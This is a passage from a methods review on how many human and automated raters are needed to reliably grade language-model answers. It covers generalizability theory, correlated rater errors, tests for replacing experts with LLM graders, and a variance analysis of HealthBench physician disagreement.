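where each term on top is a variance. New raters reduce all three parts, but asking the same rater to grade again reduces only the last. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a parallel example with simulated automated graders. Running one model five times raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while running three different models once each raised it to 0.87.

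The paper is a tutorial on generalizability theory, a method that estimates how much variance comes from each source of error and then predicts how reliable other designs would be. Its simulated data also include three human raters who graded 120 short requests written by learners of English. The variance between requests was 0.871, the variance in rater severity was 0.145 and the remaining variance was 0.391.

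When every rater grades every item and only the ranking matters, differences in rater severity don't count as error, as in a consistency ICC. Only the residual variance does, and Kishore reports a reliability of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. If the level of the grades matters, severity also counts as error, and the same variances give 0.62 and 0.83. A reliability of 0.8 would take two raters for ranking and three for absolute grades.

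Averaging can also produce a grade that no expert would choose, when lasting differences between experts reflect two schools of thought. If half of all psychiatrists would give an answer a 5 and the other half a 1, a large panel's average will reliably be close to 3.

#### Ranking models

Ranking models differs from ranking answers because each model's score is an average over many answers. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error variance when every rater grades every model on every question:

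error variance = (model × question)/questions + (model × rater)/raters + remainder/(questions × raters)

The first variance on top measures how much the models' relative standing changes from question to question. The second measures how much it changes from rater to rater, for example because one rater likes a particular model's style. Rater severity drops out again, but a rater's preference for one model remains, and adding questions does not reduce it.

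Suppose the variance between models is 0.10, the model-by-question variance is 0.30, the model-by-rater variance is 0.02 and the residual variance is 0.60. With one rater and 100 questions, reliability is 0.78. Giving the same rater 200 more questions raises it to 0.81, while adding two raters on the original questions raises it to 0.90. Both options take 300 grades per model. If raters did not differ in which models they favored, the extra questions would be slightly better (0.97 against 0.95).

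The same trade-off appears in essay marking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found a reliability of 0.81 with two human raters and two writing tasks per student. Adding more tasks raised it further.

### When raters make the same mistakes

All the panel sizes above assume independent errors, but experts with the same training will tend to make some of the same mistakes.

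Suppose the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c. The variance of the panel's mean error is then E(1 + (k − 1)c)/k, where independent raters would give E/k. Comparing the two shows how many independent raters the panel is worth:

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
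| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/c. With a correlation of 0.4, a hundred raters are worth less than three independent ones.

Researchers can't detect correlated errors from the ICC, and these errors raise it. When raters make the same mistake on an item, the calculation counts the shared mistake as a real difference between that item and the others. Suppose half the variance in one rater's grades reflects the correct grades and half is error, with a correlation of 0.4 between raters' errors. The single-rater ICC will be 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the Spearman–Brown formula will give 0.96 for ten raters. But only about 0.68 of the variance in their mean grades reflects the correct grades, and adding more raters could not raise that share above about 0.71.

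Measuring c requires reference labels from outside the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference label for a panel of nine automated graders from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that independent graders with the same error rates would have achieved. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

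*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result with 21 automated graders for online-shopping data, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders. Errors correlated at 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, so adding a grader from a new family helped more than adding another version of a model already on the panel.

People seem to do better, although the evidence is thinner. Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. These raters were not panels of experts. The estimate also comes from drawing labels at random from the pooled verdicts, so it reflects that some items are hard for everyone, but not the extra similarity between people who trained or work together. The majority also supplied the reference labels,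 so an error that most people made didn't count as an error. For three specialists from one hospital, the true correlation could well be higher.

Raters who work together share some tendencies that come from their organisation, and adding more raters from the same organisation doesn't average these out. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, a study of teacher hiring, divides the rater and error variances by the number of ratings, but not the variances tied to the school.

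Discussion can also make raters' errors more alike. In the interview, Sibony describes how colleagues drift towards the boss's estimate if the boss speaks first, and he recommends collecting independent judgements before combining them. Wahid and colleagues raise the same concern about tumour boards and suggest that members write down their recommendations before the discussion. Recording grades before discussion takes a grading panel almost no extra effort and preserves the separate grades needed to measure agreement.

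### Biases that all raters share

The most stubborn errors are those that push every rater in the same direction. Wahid and colleagues give the relationship as

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Averaging the grades of k independent raters divides the variance of their errors by k but leaves their shared bias unchanged. Suppose raters grade half a point too high on average, and their individual errors vary around that with a standard deviation of one point. The mean squared error of the average grade is 1.25 with one rater, 0.50 with four and 0.31 with sixteen. Adding raters cannot reduce it below 0.25, the square of the bias, which makes up four-fifths of the error with sixteen raters.

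The Spearman–Brown formula can't reveal such a bias, because anything that all possible raters get wrong is part of its "true value".

Majority votes have the same limit. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time overall, but all of them misjudge the same 10% of answers because they still believe an outdated rule. On the other answers, each rater is right 89% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three raters is then right on 86.9% of all answers and a majority of five on 89.0%, but no panel can exceed 90%.

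A preference for some feature of the answers, such as length, can change the ranking, unlike a bias that raises every grade equally. In the neuromyelitis optica study, the specialists agreed most on completeness, and Li, Hu and colleagues suspect that length influenced those grades. Qwen's answers were the longest, at about 2,100 Chinese characters on average, and scored highest for completeness (4.12). Claude's were the shortest, at about 970, and scored lowest (3.18). Longer answers may have covered more, so the pattern doesn't prove a bias. But if all three specialists overrated long answers, that would have raised their agreement.

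Kishore built this kind of bias into the tutorial's simulated automated graders, whose grades rose with length more than the human grades did. The graders were highly reliable and met the usual standards for agreement with the human raters. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between the automated and human grades with the length of each text. That check worked because the simulated human raters didn't share the bias. If a panel's members all favour long answers, researchers could instead have them grade short and long versions of the same answer that contain the same information.

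## Simulations and statistical tests: how many ratings each use requires

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the panel size needed for a chosen reliability, but the number of ratings needed to reach a correct conclusion depends on how the ratings will be used. Ranking two models takes different data from checking whether an automated grader can substitute for a physician. Researchers have studied both uses with simulations, in which they set the right answer in advance and count how often a given number of ratings leads to it.

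### Comparing two models on a fixed budget

A study limited to 1,000 ratings can collect one on each of 1,000 items, ten on each of 100, or anything in between. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the best split between the number of items, N, and the number of ratings per item, K. The models in their study do the same task as the raters, such as labelling social media comments as toxic or not, and the better model is the one whose labels are closer to people's.

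A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), describes how this kind of simulator works:

1. The researchers take a dataset in which several people labelled each item, and fit a statistical distribution to the labels.
2. They draw N simulated items with K human labels each.
3. They draw model A's labels from the same distributions, so A imitates people perfectly. They disturb the distributions slightly for model B, so B is worse by a known amount.
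4. They score both models against the human labels and record A's lead over B.
5. They shuffle the two models' labels together and score them again, which shows how large a lead can arise by chance.
6. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of chance leads that exceed A's real lead, and a design succeeds if the p-value is below 0.05.

*Forest vs Tree* varied the number of items (N) from 100 to 50,000 and the number of ratings per item (K) from 1 to 500. On every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one way of scoring the models. The design that succeeded with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

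The best split between items and ratings per item depended on the scoring metric. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that adding items helps more when the metric only measures whether a model matches the majority verdict, while adding ratings per item helps more when it measures how well the model reproduces the whole range of opinion.

This is because a small group gives a poor estimate of how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. The share among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 15 for ten raters and 5 for 100. A metric that compares shares is therefore very noisy when K is 5. A majority verdict can also be wrong on a single comment, but these mistakes matter less when there are many comments.

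Earlier work by the same group, on numerical ratings, found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few for a reliable significance test. Korn and Welty also consider the usual one to five raters often insufficient. The figure of 1,000 ratings applies to the most favourable metric for each dataset, so a researcher who has already chosen a metric may need many more.

### When the same raters grade many items

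*Forest vs Tree* treats every label as independent, as if a different person had given each one. In most real studies, each rater grades many items, so a strict rater affects the labels on all of them. The follow-up paper measured how much this matters by resampling real labels in two ways, one of which kept track of raters across items.

It used two main datasets for this comparison. In DICES, the same 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In the Toxicity dataset, 17,280 people labelled 107,620 comments, with the same raters labelling all 20 comments in a batch. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result when the researchers randomly changed 30% of model B's labels, with the number of ratings per item in brackets.

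| Dataset | Raters tracked across items | Match with the most common label | Match with the share of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | No | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES | Yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | No | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity | Yes | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

The researchers tried only nine budgets between 100 and 50,000, so the fivefold jump for Toxicity is approximate. On DICES the required budget stayed the same, but the evidence weakened (for the most common label, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045). The difference was greater when the models were closer. With only 20% of model B's labels changed, matching the most common DICES label took 25,000 ratings without tracking, while 50,000 were not enough with it.

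The table also shows that the advice about majority verdicts does not fit every dataset. One rating per item was best for Toxicity, but 40 were best for DICES, even on the metric that uses only the most common label.

A model's average grade is less precise when a few raters each grade many answers. Suppose a tenth of the variance in single ratings comes from differences in physicians' severity. If 1,000 physicians each grade one answer, the variance of the average is 0.001 times that of a single rating. If five physicians each grade 200 answers, it is 0.1/5 + 0.9/1,000, or about 0.021 times, so the average is about as precise as one from 48 independent ratings. When the same five physicians grade two models, their severity cancels out of the comparison, and only differences in their preferences between the models have this effect.

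### What carries over to expert panels

These simulations mostly use crowd raters and subjective questions. The datasets cover toxicity, chatbot safety, tweets about jobs, and offensive language, the last rated by 4,309 people from 21 countries. None of the simulations uses specialists' ratings on a question such as whether a drug dose is correct.

A total of 1,000 ratings is not a sensible default for an expert study, which could need more or fewer. Fewer might be enough because physicians will probably agree more about a dose than members of the public do about an insult. But more might be needed because two strong medical models may differ far less in quality than a model and a copy of it with 20% or 30% of its labels changed at random.

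The advice to collect more than ten ratings per item also does not suit some expert studies well. Physicians usually grade the models' answers directly, and the model with the higher average grade is judged better. Spreading the ratings over more questions is a more efficient way to estimate these averages. An example can use the variances from the earlier one on ranking models (0.30 for changes in the models' standing from question to question, and 0.60 for the remainder) and a budget of 600 ratings per model.

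| Ratings per answer | Questions | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.0060 |

This leaves out raters' preferences for particular models, whose effect on the results depends on the total number of raters. A good design might therefore collect one rating per answer but divide the answers among a dozen physicians.

In practice, questions also cost money, especially when a specialist has to write a realistic case. If a new question costs c times as much as having one physician grade the answers to it, the most efficient number of ratings per answer is

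K = √(c × remainder variance / question variance)

With the same variances and c = 8, K is 4. Collecting several ratings per answer makes sense when questions are expensive, but c would have to reach 50 to justify ten.

More than ten raters per item can still make sense when a study measures disagreement itself, such as the share of oncologists who would accept a recommendation, but such a study also needs enough items. The DICES design with 1,000 ratings at 100 per item covers only ten conversations, and ten questions could not represent a medical specialty, however many specialists graded the answers.

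The finding about repeated raters probably applies more strongly to expert panels than to crowds, because experts are scarce and each one usually grades a larger share of the answers.

### Testing whether an automated grader can replace an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, which the automated grader also grades. The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether that rater or the automated grader agrees more with the remaining raters.

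Suppose three physicians rate an answer 4, 4 and 2, and the automated grader rates it 4. When the third physician is left out, the grader matches both remaining ratings and the third physician matches neither, so the grader is closer to them. When the first physician is left out, the grader and the first physician tie because both gave a 4.

The researcher then calculates how often the automated grader was at least as close as the physician, and how often the physician was at least as close as the automated grader, with ties counting for both. The automated grader beats the physician if its proportion is significantly higher than the physician's proportion minus a margin. After a correction for comparing it with several physicians, the grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

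The margin represents the time and money that automation saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. An automated grader can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the physician is closer on 25 of 100 items, the automated grader is closer on 15, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the physician scores 85% and the automated grader 75%, a gap within the 0.2 margin. The p-value is about 0.06, so the automated grader narrowly fails the test against this physician. With 200 items and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.01 and it would pass.

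A margin of 0.2 seems too generous for grading dangerous medical advice. The test allows the largest shortfall against experts because their time is expensive, but expert grading is often used where mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues let researchers justify a different margin, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason.

The recommended number of items comes from repeatedly drawing three raters and a set of items from real datasets. With a margin of 0.2, the best automated grader usually began to pass before 100 items, and in half the datasets before 50. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. In a separate simulation with four possible labels, an automated grader exactly as error-prone as the raters passed with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, but did not pass at margins below 0.1.

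A test that leaves out one rater at a time needs at least three raters, because with only two, the standard would be a single person's opinion. Even with three, the test is coarse, since an automated grader can beat only zero, one, two or three of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, three of which experts had graded. With instructions alone, no model passed the test on the expert-graded chatbot conversations or news summaries, but two models passed it on the third expert dataset, which covered emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers. Adding four graded examples to the instructions allowed two models to pass the test on the summaries.

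Skewed grades can make the test too easy to pass. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top grade for consistency with the original article, so an automated grader that gave every summary the top grade would pass without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer grades. This weighting would matter for a strong medical model, because a hospital most needs to find the model's few unsafe answers.

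#### When only one expert is available

The test also has a version for a single expert, whose grades become the standard. The researcher recruits less qualified raters to grade the same items, and the automated grader passes if its grades are close enough to the expert's compared with those of at least half of these raters. A company can use this version to help choose between a model and a trained student for the remaining grading. However, if the expert makes mistakes, a substitute that makes the same mistakes will score better.

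In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied both versions to German law exams. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions, with three reviewers per solution. On human-written solutions, some produced with AI help, two of six automated graders passed by beating three of the five reviewers. The single-expert version used the grade from the person who had set the problem as the standard. The study's main automated grader again beat three reviewers on human-written solutions, but none on solutions written by models.

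These results are inconclusive. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions, and the 95% interval for the main grader's share of wins ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The failure on model-written solutions may partly reflect the small sample, although the correlation with human grades was also lower for those solutions (0.64 against 0.76). Automated graders are usually used to grade models, so a test on human-written answers alone would be a poor basis for using one.

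### When raters grade different answers

The original test requires raters to grade the same items. A benchmark with dozens of physicians may not meet this requirement, because each physician has time for only a few answers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for such data. Each item still needs at least three human ratings, but they can come from different people for each item.

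The researcher draws a new sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats, and picks three human ratings for each. They then replace one of the three with the automated grade and calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The automated grader may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.56. The researcher repeats the process, usually hundreds of times, and the automated grader passes if it stays within this limit in at least 95% of the repetitions.

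In simulations, Omar and colleagues knew whether the automated grader was more accurate than the human raters. The test accepted better graders 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, and it accepted worse ones less than 5% of the time. These rates barely changed when each rater graded only a few items.

On real data, automated graders passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best instructions. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right (average human accuracy was 94%), but it does not cover cases where experts share a mistaken belief.

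The test becomes uninformative when the human raters hardly agree with each other. A grader that chose labels at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Why an automated grader can match the panel's mean better than experts match each other

Many studies use a simpler comparison, checking whether the automated grader agrees with the panel's mean more closely than the experts agree with one another. The automated grader can do this without being any better than an expert.

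The three specialists from the pregnancy question gave grades of 5, 4 and 3, which differ from one another by 1.33 points on average. An automated grader that gives a 4 matches their mean exactly, but so would a fourth specialist who gave a 4.

The same happens across many answers. Suppose that half the variance in an expert's grades comes from real differences between answers and half from individual error, and that an automated grader has just as much error.

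| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 0.50 |
| Automated grader with the mean of three experts | 0.61 |
| A fourth expert with the mean of the same three | 0.61 |
| One of the three experts with a mean that includes their own grades | 0.82 |

Averaging the three experts' grades cancels part of their individual errors, so anyone's grades will match the mean better than they match one expert's grades. This can hide a poor grader. In this example, an automated grader with twice an expert's error variance would have a correlation of 0.50 with the mean, the same as between two experts. The fair comparison is between the automated grader's correlation with the mean and a fourth expert's. The last row favors the expert, because the expert's own errors are part of the mean.

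In *What Users Cannot See*, by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), two raters from a professional counselling programme graded 60 chatbot replies to people in distress. The raters' kappa with each other was only 0.40 on how far a reply endorsed the person's own view of events, while two automated graders had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the mean of the two raters. Chi and colleagues warn that averaging can produce this gap and that it does not mean the automated graders outperformed people.

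Averaging probably explains only part of this gap. If kappa behaves like a correlation here, an automated grader as error-prone as one of these raters would reach a kappa of about 0.48 against the two raters' mean score. The rest of the gap could be chance, since the 95% interval for agreement between the raters ran from 0.04 to 0.64. The automated graders may also have been more consistent than either person. Sixty replies and two raters are too few to tell.

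The alternative annotator test avoids the unfair comparison because it measures the automated grader and the left-out expert against the same people. But a grader still scores better when its grades are closer to the panel's. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal automated grader under their test always predicts the panel's mean, or the majority verdict when grades are categories. In the earlier example, where psychiatrists split between 5 and 1, an automated grade of 3 would therefore do better than any psychiatrist's own grade.

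### Combining automated and expert grades

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes keeping expert grades in the final estimate, though researchers often discard them once an automated grader has passed a check. The automated grader evaluates every answer, and experts grade a random sample. In the simplest version, the researcher takes the automated grader's average and adds the average difference in the sample (expert grade minus automated grade).

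Suppose an automated grader passes 90% of 2,000 answers. In the sample that experts also graded, it passes 92% and the experts pass 86%, a difference of 6 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 90% gives a corrected pass rate of 84%. This removes the automated grader's average leniency relative to the experts, even if the grader predicts individual expert grades poorly. Poor predictions make the corrected rate less precise, so more expert reviews are needed.

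If n* is the number of expert reviews that would give the desired precision on their own, N the number of automated grades and R² the squared correlation between the two kinds of grade, Kim's variance formula gives

expert reviews = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

For a precision equal to 200 expert reviews, with 2,000 automated grades:

| Correlation | R² | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
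| 0.55 | 0.3 | 145 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 106 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 22 |

Additional automated grades soon stop helping. At an R² of 0.7, even an unlimited number would leave 60 expert reviews to do. For the model-written law solutions in *BenGER*, where the correlation was 0.64, the formula gives 124 reviews. (The human grade there was a mean of three reviewers, so each review would also need three people.)

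Kim also suggests concentrating expert time where the automated grader is weakest. In one example, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 grades and 0.3 for the other half. The most efficient design uses 33 expert reviews for the first half and 61 for the second. The saving over an even split is usually modest, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim compared.

This method seems better suited to high-stakes evaluation than replacing experts outright, because experts keep checking the automated grader on the answers under study. It requires a good advance estimate of R², and a small pilot could make the automated grader look more useful than it is. It also treats the experts' grades as the target, so any error the experts share remains. Dividing the 65 reviews among several physicians is still better than giving them all to one.

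### How the size of the human reference changes results

A small human panel can also distort conclusions about automated graders. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. The researchers estimated how many independent people would show the same variety of errors as the 32 models, then repeated the estimate with fewer human labels as the reference.

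| Human labels per question | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.35 | 4.36 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 5.10 | 5.12 |
| 100 | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The models' answers were the same in every row. With five human labels, the panel of models appeared 21% to 34% smaller than with 100, because an error in the human reference affects every model's apparent error in the same way. If 75 of 100 people would say yes to a question but only three of the five chosen do, the reference is 15 percentage points too low for all 32 models. The models seem to share a mistake that came from the small human sample.

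The raters were not experts, and these figures describe the variety of the models' errors rather than the models' accuracy, so they do not show how many physicians a medical reference needs. But the mechanism applies to any small panel. A study that uses three specialists as its reference may overstate how similar automated graders' errors are, especially on questions where specialists disagree.

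### Agreement between automated graders is not validity

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that automated graders can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In the study, GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students trained in the court's case law graded the analyses under an expert's supervision. They checked whether each analysis included the four steps of the court's reasoning and graded how thoroughly it covered them. Three leading models graded the same analyses using the same criteria.

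The automated graders agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But their grades were only weakly related to the students' mean, and Raina and colleagues conclude that they are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. Models trained on similar text may give higher grades to answers with the same features, such as a clear structure, whether or not the legal argument is sound.

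The first half of that conclusion is generous, since 0.41 is well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. The second half is less certain than it sounds, because the students' mean was a poor standard. If their alpha of 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the mean of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even an automated grader that gave every analysis its true grade would correlate with that mean at only about 0.48. A weak match could therefore come from bad automated grading, noisy human grading or both.

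The students' alpha was probably low partly because their grades varied little. They found the four steps in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the instructions GPT-5.4 had received, and their average grades for thoroughness ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. Their alpha was below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend, so a formal replacement test on these grades would not have resolved the question. A fairer test of the automated graders would use more raters and include some clearly flawed analyses.

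## A large physician dataset: where disagreement comes from

Few expert studies have enough grades to show why raters disagree, but HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, does. It contains 5,000 conversations in which a patient, a member of the public or a health professional writes to a language model. The model under test writes the next reply.

Physicians wrote the rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, and a researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* praised that range. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues,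 *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An automated grader, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets.

To check the automated grader, OpenAI had physicians also judge replies against 34 general criteria, called consensus criteria. One might require the reply to tell a user with an emergency to go to hospital. A physician read the conversation, the reply and one criterion, then marked the criterion "met" or "not met". Each item is one reply judged on one criterion.

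### How often the physicians agreed

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these grades. The dataset has 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 items. Most items (94.1%) had exactly two graders, and the rest had three to five. The physicians marked "met" in 77% of judgments and disagreed on 22.5% of items.

Physicians agreed on 77.5% of items, mostly that the reply met the criterion. If every item had two physicians, these figures would mean that both marked "met" on about 66% of items and both marked "not met" on about 12%. When one physician found a fault, the other would have found it only about half the time.

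Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, found the same skew while testing automated graders for a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On a subset of 6,853 items, a rule that marked everything "met" matched the physicians on 85.2% of the items where the physicians agreed with each other. The grader Ren chose matched them on 81.6%, but it identified 68% of the failures, while the rule identified none.

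Studies of HealthBench therefore usually report macro F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For two raters, the F1 for "met" is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of times both said "met" and d is the number of times they disagreed. The F1 for "not met" works the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two. The percentages above give 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", so macro F1 is about 0.68. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for the physicians against one another and 0.698 for an automated grader, Gemma-4-31B. Borgohain and Mariathas quote OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4.1, which is 0.709. They also quote 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, which is probably macro F1 for different types of conversation, since raw agreement is higher.

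### Dividing up the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much of the variation comes from each grouping in the data:

grade = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is severity. The criterion effect reflects how easy a criterion is to meet.

| Source | Variance | Share |
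|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the residual as pattern noise and occasion noise, the parts of rater error that vary from item to item. But their model has no term for the item itself. If both physicians mark a plainly bad reply "not met", the residual includes that shared verdict, even though it reflects a real difference between replies. In generalizability theory, differences in the thing being measured don't count as error. *Distinguishing between enduring and dynamic concussion symptoms* applies this principle to differences between patients.

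The disagreement rate lets us roughly separate the two. With yes-or-no grades, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.113. Subtracting the part due to differences in physicians' severity leaves 0.108, which is 60% of the total variance. The other 22 percentage points of the residual then come from real differences between replies. Borgohain and Mariathas don't make this split.

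The clinicians in HealthBench and MedHELM were about equally reliable. In MedHELM, the intraclass correlation was 0.43, which is the share of variance due to the items. The equivalent in HealthBench is about 0.38 (the criterion's 15.8% plus the 22%). The paper instead compares the 0.43 with its 2.4%, which is the share due to the raters, where low is good, and suggests that yes-or-no grading may explain why its figure is so much lower.

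### What the shares mean for choosing raters

A physician variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. A physician who is stricter than average by that amount would mark about 70% of typical items "met" instead of 77%. These differences cause few of the disagreements. If all physicians were equally strict, the disagreement rate would fall only from 22.5% to about 21.6%.

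It is therefore unsurprising that removing outliers hardly helped. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians whose grading was unusually variable, removed their grades and recalculated the disagreement rate, which changed by 0.06 percentage points. Seven people are under 4% of the physicians, and most disagreements were between physicians with ordinary severity who judged a particular reply differently. (The test is also a blunt one, because removing one of an item's two grades leaves nothing to compare.)

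Screening out strict or lenient physicians would therefore do little to improve agreement. Strictness matters more for a model's average score. It contributes 6.6 points to the standard error if one physician grades every reply and 2.5 points if seven share the grading.

Physicians are not interchangeable, even though the physician share of the variance is small. Two of them can each pass 77% of replies but fail different ones. One might fail replies that lack an emergency referral but accept those without follow-up questions, while the other does the opposite. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to have a separate standard for each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half. If that drop reflects physicians' own readings of the criteria, those readings account for about 8% of the variance, more than three times as much as physicians' overall strictness.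 Agreeing on what each criterion requires before grading might then help more than selecting physicians by strictness.

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, warn that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build in regional biases and the idiosyncrasies of individual clinicians. The 2.4% figure is evidence against only one kind of idiosyncrasy, a general tendency to be strict or lenient. It does not address regional bias, which the physicians may share.

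The criterion's 15.8% share matters mostly for assigning work to physicians. Pass rates vary across criteria with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a physician who happens to get the hard criteria will look strict. Giving each physician a similar mix of criteria avoids this.

Criteria differed less in how much disagreement they caused. In a separate model of whether the physicians disagreed on an item, the criterion explained 3.9% of the variance, or 6.9% with a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Even 3.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the disagreement rate across criteria. Physicians might disagree on 15% of items for one criterion and 30% for another, which is enough to make the criteria with the most disagreement worth rewriting.

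### What predicted disagreement

Missing information was the clearest predictor of disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 items.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
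| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed 28% of the time when a conversation had missing context or ambiguous wording and 13.2% of the time when it had no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. For example, if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician might accept a reply that gives the usual range, while another might fail it for not asking about the weight. A second set of labels showed a similar but weaker pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of items where the user had given too little context and 25.8% where there was enough.

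For genuine medical uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't settle the question, the odds ratio for disagreement was 1.01, though the 95% interval (0.82 to 1.25) doesn't rule out a modest effect. This is surprising, since one would expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no clear answer. The reason may be that they were judging things like whether a reply admits the evidence is weak, which physicians can agree on even if they would choose different treatments. Of HealthBench's seven themes, responding to uncertainty had the least disagreement (19.2%) and asking for missing context had the most (30.0%). A panel that had to decide which treatment was right might well disagree more on uncertain questions.

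Physicians also disagreed more on borderline replies. Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the share of "met" verdicts it received. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of items in the lowest quality bin, where under half the verdicts were "met", and on 1.9% of items where more than 94% were.

Much of that contrast is circular, because a reply with almost no "not met" verdicts leaves almost no room for disagreement. When the researchers measured quality without using the item in question, the variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, still far more than chance would produce. They conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies. The evidence is stronger for clearly good replies, because the lowest bin mixes very bad replies with ones that nearly half the verdicts favoured.

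Whether a physician's specialty matched the question had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. The dataset doesn't record physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer them. A language model sorted the questions by specialty, and each physician was assigned the specialty they graded most often. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's grading. A cardiologist who mostly graded general questions would count as a family doctor. Family and internal medicine also made up 41% of the conversations, and many physicians can judge those. The result is poor evidence that specialist questions don't need specialist graders.

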